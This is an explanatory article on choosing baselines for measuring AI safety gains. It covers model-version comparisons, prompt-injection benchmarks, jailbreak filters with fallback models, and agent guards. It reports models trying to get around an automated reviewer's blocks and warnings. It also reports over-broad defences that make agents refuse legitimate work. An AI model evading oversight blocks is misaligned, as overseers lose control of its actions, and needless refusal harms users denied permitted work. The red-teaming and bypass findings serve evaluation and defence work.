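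The table doesn't show why Astra did better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions alignment improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, as well as new training against attacks. OpenAI also trained Astra specifically to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy. Astra is also more capable, and in tests full of ambiguous instructions and look-alike files, a model that reads more carefully should make fewer mistakes even if its developer adds no safety training. OpenAI switched only the confirmation policy on and off, and it did so with both models, so the policy's effect can be separated from the upgrade's.

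Two other tests make it more likely that the improvement is real. OpenAI built both after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have trained on them. In one, after an automatic reviewer blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, after a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are good evidence that Astra as a whole improved, but they don't show which part of its training was responsible.

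A new version can also fail less often and still pose more risk. Astra is the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If such a model misbehaves half as often as the previous one but can do ten times the damage, the expected harm is higher.

### Which earlier version?

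"The previous version" can mean several things when a company sells several models. In an automated audit, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour in its new model than in Claude Opus 5, released in July, but less than in Mythos 5, the new model's direct predecessor. Whether the new model counts as an improvement therefore depends on which older model is the baseline.

The old version may also have changed since its release. OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5 Instant three times. On difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, it scored 0.913 in its original form, 0.959 after an update in May and 0.967 after another in June. These scores are the share of answers that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.959 in August, so its failure rate of 4.1% was less than half the original GPT-5.5 Instant's 8.7%, but about a quarter higher than the June version's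 3.3%. OpenAI generally compares new models with the latest version of an older model. This suits a user deciding whether to switch today, but the baseline can change while keeping the same name.

In some products, an older model answers some of the requests sent to the new one. When a filter blocks Fable 5.1 from handling a request about cybersecurity or biology, a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, ran an automated attacker against Claude models in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 9.70% on Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the answered requests to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those to Fable 5, so the test mostly compared Opus 4.8 with itself. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, although the filter may have diverted the more dangerous ones.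 The overall rates are still fair for users, who get the same fallback, but they contain very little information about the new model.

### When the test changes

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which it built with model developers and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. The attacks come from public competitions, and in each one the attacker tries to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment. The scores below estimate the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

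Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a score of 2.0% for that model. The September card for Fable 5.1 reports a score of 4.8% for Opus 5.

| | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Safeguards during the test | None beyond the model | Standard filters, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
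| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% |

Fable 5.1's score of 1.0% is 50% lower than Opus 5's July score and 79% lower than Opus 5's September score. The September comparison is the fair one because both models faced the same attacks with the same kind of setup. If the baseline is Fable 5, which scored 6.5% in September, the reduction is 85%.

Opus 5's score more than doubled, but Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the new attacks from that of the new setup. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores give some evidence about the attacks, since Sol doesn't fall back to a Claude model. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card, which used a nearly identical edition of the larger benchmark. The new attacks are therefore probably harder, unless the two tests used different versions of Sol or different safeguards. But Sol's score rose by only about a third, so readers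 can't convert old scores into new ones by multiplying by a single factor.

Fable 5.1's score is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, a count that small could arise by chance from a true rate a third as high as the measured rate, or more than twice as high. An advantage over the September figure for Opus 5 would hold across that range, but one over the July figure might not.

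### Re-run and remembered baselines

Testers can run the old version again alongside the new one, or they can copy its score from an earlier report. Copied scores are risky baselines even when nobody has deliberately changed the test.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, measured one baseline twice. They studied a defence that writes its own security rules in response to attacks on an agent. They planted a single attack that caused it to write rules so broad that the agent refused legitimate requests, such as adding someone to a chat channel. In this baseline state, the agent completed 36% of 50 legitimate tasks in one batch of runs and 52% of 50 in another. The 95% confidence intervals, 24–50% and 38–65%, overlap, so chance could account for the difference.

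Suppose someone then repairs the defence and the agent completes 60% of the tasks. This hypothetical repair has gained 8 or 24 points, depending on which batch supplies the baseline. Noor and Jiang avoided the problem by measuring a new baseline in the same batch as the repairs they tested and never comparing across batches. Using the same batch removes differences in conditions between batches, but reducing the chance variation within a batch takes more runs.

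A baseline copied from an earlier report can also carry over a mistake. Gray Swan discovered that models had reasoned before answering in some runs that Anthropic's earlier cards labeled "without thinking". For attacks on agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in the September runs, which used the corrected setting. The September runs also included fallbacks, so the correction may not explain the whole increase. If attacks on a new model succeeded 2% of the time, its rate would be about five times Opus 5's July figure but only a little over half the September one.

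Changing a test can raise some models' scores and lower others. Between the same two cards, Opus 5's refusal rate on malicious coding requests fell from 89.0% to 83.6% and Sonnet 5's fell from 92.4% to 90.7%, while Mythos 5's rose slightly. Anthropic attributes the differences to updates to the evaluation. The new model refused 90.3%, which is 6.7 points higher than Opus 5's re-run score but only 1.3 points higher than its score in the earlier card.

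Outsiders can't re-run the old model once a company has withdrawn it, and a changed product may no longer offer the old configuration.

### Attacks made for the old model

A fixed list of attacks can give the newer model an advantage, as in NIST's hijacking tests, and re-running the old model doesn't remove it. In red-teaming competitions, people tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting. Anthropic warned in its July card that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results weren't directly comparable because that model had been a target in the competition. The September card leaves out all models that the competitions targeted, which allowed Anthropic to include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

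OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has the same bias. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. This tests whether Astra has merely learned to resist familiar attackers, but the older models are still at a disadvantage, because that attacker could also have written its prompts to get past them.

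The size of the improvement also differs between test sets. On OpenAI's indirect prompt injections, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a 94% relative reduction. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a 69% reduction. The measures differ, so the two reductions aren't strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI's test uses the same family of automated attackers as Astra's training, and outside attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that family.

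OpenAI also ran jailbreak attackers that read each model's answers and changed their strategy over several turns. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

Gray Swan's coding tests show how much can depend on the choice of attacker. The company trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. It later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with the models' reasoning on and Anthropic's dedicated guard against prompt injection off:

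| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacker | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Stronger attacker | 90.93% | 56.87% |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but Fable 5.1 looks clearly better against the stronger one. A choice between the models based on one row would therefore depend on the attacker. Both attackers trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so neither row estimates the risk in ordinary use.

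### Prompts that the old model failed

Developers often collect test prompts from the failures of earlier models. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are difficult conversations based on real use, built around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI introduced them because models had become too good at its previous tests for the scores to show much progress. Testing on past failures is a sensible way to find out what still needs fixing, but it can make the next model look better than it is.

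In an invented example, an old model fails half the time on each of 100 prompts and never fails on the other 900, so its overall failure rate is 5%. Testers run every prompt once and turn the 50 or so failures into a new test. If they use the original runs, the old model's failure rate on this test is 100%. If they run it again, the rate is about 50%, because the model fails each of these prompts only half the time and the testers kept the ones it happened to fail on the first run.

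Now the developer releases a model that is no safer. It also has 100 weak spots and fails on them half the time, but they are randomly spread among the 1,000 prompts. Only about 5 of the 50 test prompts will be among its weak spots, and it will fail on two or three of those, so its failure rate on the test is about 5%.

| | All 1,000 prompts | Test made from old failures |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original runs | 5% | 100% |
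| Old model, run again | 5% | 50% |
| New model | 5% | 5% |

The fall from 100% to 50% is regression to the mean, because cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time. Running the old model again accounts for this fall but not for the one from 50% to 5%, which happens because the testers searched for the old model's weaknesses and not for the new one's. They could remove this bias too by choosing prompts without looking at either model's answers, or by collecting failures from both models with equal effort. The first option requires many prompts if failures are rare, since most prompts won't produce one.

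How much this affects the comparison of Astra with Sol depends on which models' failures went into the benchmarks. OpenAI introduced the benchmarks before it released Sol, so many of the failures presumably came from older models. Sol may share more weaknesses with those models than Astra does, which would bias the comparison against Sol, though less than if OpenAI has since added Sol's own failures. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use, but this warning concerns the absolute rates and doesn't correct the difference between the models.

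OpenAI's test for factual errors uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported a mistake, and one of its measures is whether the new model makes the same mistake. The model that originally made the mistake might not repeat it if run again, so the proper baseline is how often that model repeats the mistake, which will usually be well below 100%.

A similar problem can arise when testers write a scenario from scratch. OpenAI built a simulated message board containing improper instructions and repeatedly revised the test to bring out bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If the revisions continued until Sol misbehaved, part of the gap is due to the test having been tailored to Sol, and the same effort with Astra might have brought out bad behaviour too.

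### Changes without a starting rate

Google's model cards for Gemini give the difference between each model's score and its predecessor's, but not the scores themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.17 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on an automated test of text safety, where a higher score is worse. The card describes the two models' overall performance as similar.

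Whether that is a fair description depends on the missing rate. If the score is the percentage of answers that violate the safety policies, the same change could mean any of the following:

| If Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate was | Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate is | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.67% | 234% |
| 2% | 3.17% | 59% |
| 30% | 31.17% | 4% |

In the bottom row the models are indeed similar. In the top row, violations have more than tripled.

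Improvements are just as hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the violation rate on the multilingual safety test fell by 5.45 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Since a rate can't be negative, the older model's rate must have been at least 5.45%. If it was exactly 5.45%, the new version eliminated the violations, but if it was 50%, the new version reduced them by only about 11%.

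Some of the cards are also ambiguous about units. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a change of "-10.4%" in unjustified refusals compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the older model wrongly refused 20% of borderline requests, an absolute change would bring the rate to 9.6%, while a relative change would bring it to 17.9%. The change is probably absolute, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) calls its figures absolute percentage changes and the more recent Flash cards refer to percentage points.

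Readers can't add up the changes Google reports between successive versions to get a longer trend, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns in each of these model cards that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. For example, text safety improved by 1.35 points from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 and worsened by 1.17 from 3.6 to 3.7, but these figures don't establish that 3.7 is slightly ahead of 3.5.

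Google also reviews flagged answers by hand, and reports that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. That is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but the same automated grader also measured the gains, and it can make mistakes there too. If reviewers correct its errors only where the new model scored worse, the comparison will favour the new model.

### Small steps that add up

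A developer might approve each release on the condition that it is no more than 5% worse than the one before. Suppose that attackers succeed in 2% of attempts against the first version and that every new version uses up its full allowance. After ten releases, the rate is

2% × 1.05^10 = 3.26%

The tenth successor is 63% worse than the original, even though every release passed. If each of n releases is worse than the one before it by a fraction m, the final rate is the original rate times (1 + m)^n.

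At the recent pace of Gemini Flash releases, ten upgrades would take about a year. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, 3.6 to 21 July, 3.7 to 13 August and 3.8 to 2 September. Google based each of the last three on the model before it, and the latest card is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). There is no sign that Gemini's safety has drifted in this way, but an outsider couldn't tell from the published changes.

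Comparing each release only with the one before it is unlikely to reveal a gradual rise in the attack success rate. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2.1% rate from a 2.0% one, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 315,000 independent attempts against each version. If the rate drifts from 2% in the first release to 3.26% in the last, detecting the difference between those two releases with the same probability would take only about 2,500 attempts against each.

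Dismissing a regression because it isn't statistically significant is risky. On tests with harmful requests that combine text and images, OpenAI found that Astra generally improved on Sol, and that its worse result in the hate category was not significant. A single result like this may well be noise, but if a developer applies the same rule to every release, real losses too small for the test to detect will also get through. A stricter rule would require the confidence interval to exclude any worsening beyond a set margin. Losses within that margin can still add up over several releases, so the developer also needs a fixed limit, such as a maximum failure rate or a comparison with one early version.

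A fixed early version is useful as a baseline only if the test can still distinguish between models. Anthropic retired an earlier prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own benchmarks for the same reason. After such a change, the developer can continue the long comparison only by running the early version on the new test, so it has to keep that version usable.

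## Filters compared with the same model unfiltered

A filter processes text outside the model, so testers can switch it off without changing the model's weights. The model then has the same abilities and refusal training with and without the filter, which isn't guaranteed when the baseline is a helpful-only copy or an earlier version.

An input filter reads the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer as the model writes it. Each scores how harmful the text seems. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer or cuts it off. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

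Testers can often observe both of Holland's outcomes for the same conversation. They let the model answer without a filter, save the answer and run the filter on it. If the answer is harmful and the filter flags it, the filter would have prevented that harm. Chance differences between two runs of the model can't affect the result, because both outcomes come from the same answer. This only works up to the first block, because a saved conversation doesn't show what the attacker would have tried after being blocked.

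### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built input and output filters for Anthropic's Claude models. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, had a helpful-only model write requests and answers on those topics, and trained the filters on this text. The output filter updates its score after every token (a word or part of one), so it can stop an answer partway through.

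In an automated test, Sharma and colleagues attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ten questions about chemical weapons, disguised in many ways. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and tested the filters on 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the filters' training data. Without the filters, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With them, fewer than 5% did; *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, gives the figure as 4.4%. The filters therefore cut the success rate by about 82 percentage points, a relative reduction of 95%. Sharma and colleagues used their jailbreak dataset to help choose the filters' thresholds, which may make the filters look slightly better than they are, although tuning only two thresholds allows little overfitting.

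On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Anthropic's chat app, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With a count that small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

A blocked answer can still do harm if the filter stops it too late. In a check on 10,000 attacks, the filters blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of all attacks the user would have seen harmful text before the answer stopped. A tester who counts every block as a success would miss these cases.

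The best-known result in the paper comes from a different filter, an earlier prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Nobody spent thousands of hours attacking the filter that added only 0.38 points, so the two results don't show that any single filter is both that robust and that unobtrusive.

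### The next generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later had people attack a filter of the original design with a more practical threshold. The attackers found four strategies that worked on all eight target questions, after 27 hours on average.

The researchers then built three successors. The first, an exchange classifier, evaluates the answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to recognise. The second adds an initial classifier that uses less compute, so that the more compute-intensive one runs only on suspicious exchanges. The third, the production system, does the first screening with a probe, a very small classifier that uses internal activations the model already computes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

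In this study, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

| Filter | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Per 1,000 queries | Ordinary queries refused | Cost relative to original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
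| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

This red-teaming has no comparison group without a filter. It uses the unfiltered model only to set the standard for how detailed an answer must be, so the table compares filters with one another. The models behind the filters also differ, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first row to Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues expect this difference to matter little, because earlier results suggested that the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the classifier.

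Anthropic's headline 87% drop in refusals comes from comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the table, the original design refuses 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The production system also refuses more than either of the other two new filters. The 0.38% is a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. Since a conversation can contain many queries, the same filter would usually have a higher rate per conversation.

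The cost reduction has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as 40-fold, but their baseline is the exchange classifier, which costs 50% more than the original design. Compared with the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Either way, Anthropic estimates that the new filter adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that the production system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. If it and the original design were equally vulnerable, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would still split at least this favourably for the production system about 15% of the time. Even that figure depends on treating the queries as independent, although many were variations on one person's idea.

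### Which unfiltered model?

The unfiltered model can be refusal-trained or helpful-only. Sharma and colleagues ran both kinds on a random sample of prompts people had written to attack the prototype. In the automated test, the helpful-only figure follows from how they selected the prompts.

| Test | Helpful-only, no filter | Refusal-trained, no filter | Refusal-trained, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
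| Prompts written to attack the prototype | 16% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Automated attacks on chemical weapons questions | close to 100% | 86% | below 5% |

In the automated test, using the helpful-only model as the baseline would credit the filters with a reduction of about 14 percentage points that came from refusal training. Anthropic's summary avoids this error because its 86% baseline is the rate for a model with refusal training, although the summary calls it an "unguarded model".

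The choice of baseline matters more when refusals are strong. In a hypothetical example, attackers always succeed against a helpful-only model. Refusal training stops 90% of their attacks, and a filter independently stops 90% of the rest.

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 100% | 10% |
| Refusal-trained model | 10% | 1% |

The same filter lowers the success rate by 90 points for the top model and by 9 points for the bottom one. A developer deciding whether to add the filter to an existing product needs the bottom row. The top row shows how much protection the filter would still give if attackers found a reliable way around the refusals.

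The two mitigations are unlikely to be independent. If both miss the same cleverly worded requests, the bottom-right rate will be higher than 1%, and only testing that arm would show this.

### The same budget for the attacker

The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts from the attacks on the prototype. Sharma and colleagues attribute this low rate to attackers changing the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Someone using the helpful-only model would have had no reason to change their questions. Reusing prompts written for the filtered system therefore makes the unfiltered one look safer than it is and understates the filter's effect.

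Testing a filter only on attacks written without it in mind overstates the filter's benefit, because it leaves out what attackers would try once the filter had blocked them. Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) found that many defences that did well against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. Giving attackers an equal budget with and without the filter avoids both this bias and the opposite one, if they get the same number of queries or hours, the same information about the system and the same feedback.

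Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, an outside partner tested the model with harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. It complied with none of the requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had learned by 12 June that researchers at Amazon could get past the filter. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for more than two weeks.

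Anthropic then retrained the filter, which now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is again for a known attack, so it shows that the retraining worked but is little evidence of how well the filter would block a new technique. The retrained filter also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic gives no rate.

Equal budgets are hard to arrange. The filters in the 2026 study were not all tested equally, so Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. But an expert's query is more likely to find a vulnerability than a beginner's. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, while experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

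A determined attacker may eventually succeed against any filter, so the effort required can be more informative than the success rate. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining universal jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Testing the same model without the filter would show how much of that effort is due to the filter.

Success rates can also hide a drop in answer quality. Cunningham and colleagues took two disguises that attackers had used against the original filter and applied them to difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32% with one disguise and 49% with the other. An attacker who uses these disguises to get past the filter therefore gets worse answers than someone using the same model without a filter.

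### Would a simpler filter do as well?

Comparing a filtered model with the same model unfiltered shows whether the filter works, but not whether training it was worth the effort. To judge that, the filter should be compared with an alternative that takes little work to set up, such as a list of forbidden words or a general-purpose model instructed to flag harmful text.

Sharma and colleagues tried three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as filters. One received only instructions, one reasoned before deciding, and one also saw 32 examples. The trained filters, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attacks than any of the three, refused fewer ordinary conversations, and cost less to run. This is good evidence that training helped, at least for this narrow subject.

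On a broader range of harms, the advantage can disappear. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, tested filters on fixed sets of harmful and harmless text:

| Filter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 (trained) | 77% |
| WildGuard (trained) | 86% |
| Llama-3-70B with a simple prompt | 63% |
| Llama-3-70B with a prompt that asks for reasoning | 86% |
| CourtGuard on Llama-3-70B, two rounds of debate | 86% |

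Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, matches the best trained filter when given one prompt but does far worse when given another. A developer could therefore make almost any trained filter look worthwhile by comparing it with a carelessly prompted model. CourtGuard, in which copies of a model argue over whether a text violates a written policy, is no more accurate on average when run on Llama-3-70B than the better prompt alone. Its main advantage is that users can change the policy without retraining anything.

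The two studies don't contradict each other. Sharma and colleagues trained their filters for one narrow subject and tested them on disguised attacks, while Suleymanov and colleagues used general-purpose filters and many ordinary examples. Neither study includes a keyword list among its baselines. A keyword list would take almost no compute to run and would probably catch blunt requests, so researchers need to judge a more compute-intensive filter by how well it handles the cases the list misses.

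### Fable, Mythos and the fallback model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are nearly a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same model. They have identical weights, but Fable, which is open to the public, has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for vetted users and has some of those filters relaxed.

When Fable's filters block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, so a test with the filters on involves two models. Anthropic disabled this fallback for the cybersecurity tests it ran when it launched Fable 5, and Fable made no progress on them. With the fallback enabled, users would have got whatever help Opus 4.8 could give.

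In September 2026, Anthropic used the fallback to Opus 4.8 in an argument about Fable 5.1. The filter fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity ability, so Fable's performance on such tasks is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable provides no uplift relative to Opus 4.8 and didn't publish separate scores for it. Fable may still provide uplift compared with using no model, because Opus 4.8 is capable and may itself help an attacker.

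The argument also depends on the filter firing in real misuse as reliably as it did in the tests. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, s_F the attacker's success rate when the fallback model answers, and s_M the rate when Fable's own model answers. Treating each attack as a single request, the success rate against the whole product is

r × s_F + (1 − r) × s_M

and the uplift relative to the fallback model is

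(1 − r) × (s_M − s_F)

The uplift is zero if r is 100%, whatever the two models can do. Otherwise it grows with the gap between them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to write working exploits for known flaws in the browser Firefox, and with all safeguards off it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Opus 4.8 would succeed in 20%:

| Filter catches | Success rate against Fable | Uplift relative to Opus 4.8 | Reduction relative to Mythos |
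|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0 points | 78 points |
| 95% | 24% | 4 points | 74 points |
| 50% | 59% | 39 points | 39 points |

Each new model raises s_M. If the fallback stays the same, a filter that misses a fixed share of attacks therefore lets through more uplift with every release.

Anthropic has several kinds of evidence about r. On a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, the filter's recall (the share of harmful examples that it flags) was at the top of the scale. This shows that the filter recognises the categories it should block. But a separate test on finding vulnerabilities used examples that Anthropic's monitoring probes had selected from real traffic. If those probes miss the same disguised requests as the filter's probe, the test will omit those requests and overstate recall.

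Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, detect when the filter blocked it, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The attacker had the same budget for each model, but this test compared the new version with the old one rather than with Mythos or Opus 4.8.

Three outside companies also attacked Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. Zero successes in 100 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable to find flaws in code, which Anthropic permits, but not to produce a working exploit.

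The third company, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable for about 74 hours with over 6,500 requests and did not get a complete exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers kept their goal hidden and got permitted help from Fable with parts of a task. In four of those sessions, they produced a working exploit by using a less capable model for the critical steps.

These four cases are the hardest for Anthropic's argument because Fable's own model answered at least some of the requests, so the fallback comparison doesn't cover them. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results on their own. That prediction may be right, but testing it would require the same people to spend the same time on the same tasks with only the weaker model.

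Anthropic had made a related argument about the Amazon bypass in June. It found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. The filter failed to block something it was set to block, but the comparison with weaker models suggests that the failure did little harm. Anthropic doesn't specify how many attempts or hints the weaker models had, and a flaw is easier to find when one knows where to look.

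Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that also measures how much an attacker gains over the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. The same filter failure is severe in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw, and has a severity of zero today, when every scanner detects it.

### Harmless requests

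A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of 0%. CourtGuard's evaluation includes a set of 50 successful attacks with no harmless examples, so such a filter would score 100% on it. WildGuard scored 100% on this set, which is impressive only because it also did well on the sets that mix harmful and harmless examples.

A small version of the filter ShieldGemma was 64% accurate on a set of real conversations, most of them presumably harmless, even though it caught almost none of the harmful ones. Accuracy alone can therefore make a filter that blocks almost nothing look passable.

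The prototype and a later, improved version of it show how much information the success rate leaves out:

| | Attack success rate | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.5% | about 44% |
| Improved version | lower still | about 1.7% |
| Blocking everything (hypothetical) | 0% | 100% |

Going by the middle column alone, blocking everything is the best option and the prototype is almost as good as the improved version. The improved version had one advantage because the attackers had tailored their prompts to the prototype.

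The refusal rate depends on whose requests the testers count. The chemical weapons filter that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on general traffic blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry exam questions and 26% of a harder set. Few people ask a chatbot about advanced chemistry, so the average increase over all traffic can be tiny even if the filter is a serious obstacle for chemists.

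Developers can also disagree about which blocks are mistakes. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its September report defines false positives as uses that the filter isn't intended to block. By that definition, a security researcher's legitimate request that falls within the margin isn't a false positive, but the researcher still can't use the model for it. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5.

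The fairest way to compare two filters is to set their thresholds so that both block the same share of harmless requests, and then measure how many attacks each one stops. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a public collection of chatbot conversations, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%. On Anthropic's own traffic, however, the original design refused almost twice as often as the exchange classifier, so filters matched on one set of requests may not match on another.

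A fall in refusals is equally hard to interpret by itself. At launch, Fable 5 sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the fallback model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The filter may have become better at telling harmless biology from dangerous biology, or it may now let more of both through. Finding out which would require running the old and new filters on the same dangerous requests.

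## Agent guards compared with the same agent undefended

Filters protect against users who want something harmful, whereas many agent guards protect against prompt injection, in which an outside attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, since the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can hijack every agent that summarises it.

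A guard can check each tool result, such as a web page or a file, before the model uses it. To do this, it has to recognise an attack in text that may be full of legitimate instructions, like an installation guide. A guard can also check the agent's next tool call, such as a payment or a deletion. This lets it block a payment the user never asked for without finding the text that caused it, but doesn't help if the attack only distorts the agent's summary of a document. Anthropic's auto mode does both, using prompt injection probes to inspect tool results and a classifier that can block tool calls.

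### The undefended scaffold

The baseline for either kind of guard is the undefended scaffold: the same model with the same prompt, tools, settings and step limit, doing the same tasks under the same attacks, with only the guard switched off. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations, uses a stricter definition. The undefended results must come from the same run of the experiment as the defended ones, never from another run. Each run has four arms:

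| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence off** | How well the agent normally works | How often attacks succeed |
| **Defence on** | What the defence costs in ordinary work | How often attacks still succeed |

The researchers test a defence with attacks that succeed against the undefended agent often enough for the test to detect an improvement. They also don't let a defence score well by making the agent refuse to act.

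Installing a guard often means adding a prompt or another layer of software, and either can change the results by itself. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports safety tests of six models in different scaffolds. One scaffold splits each task into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Averaged over all six models, it seemed to help slightly. The scaffold also usually dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, so a change in the test's format could be mistaken for a change in the model's safety.

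Prompt wording can matter as much. Instructions to look for bias lowered scores on a bias test by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. If a developer introduces a guard together with a prompt like that, the guard may look useless because the prompt lowered the scores.

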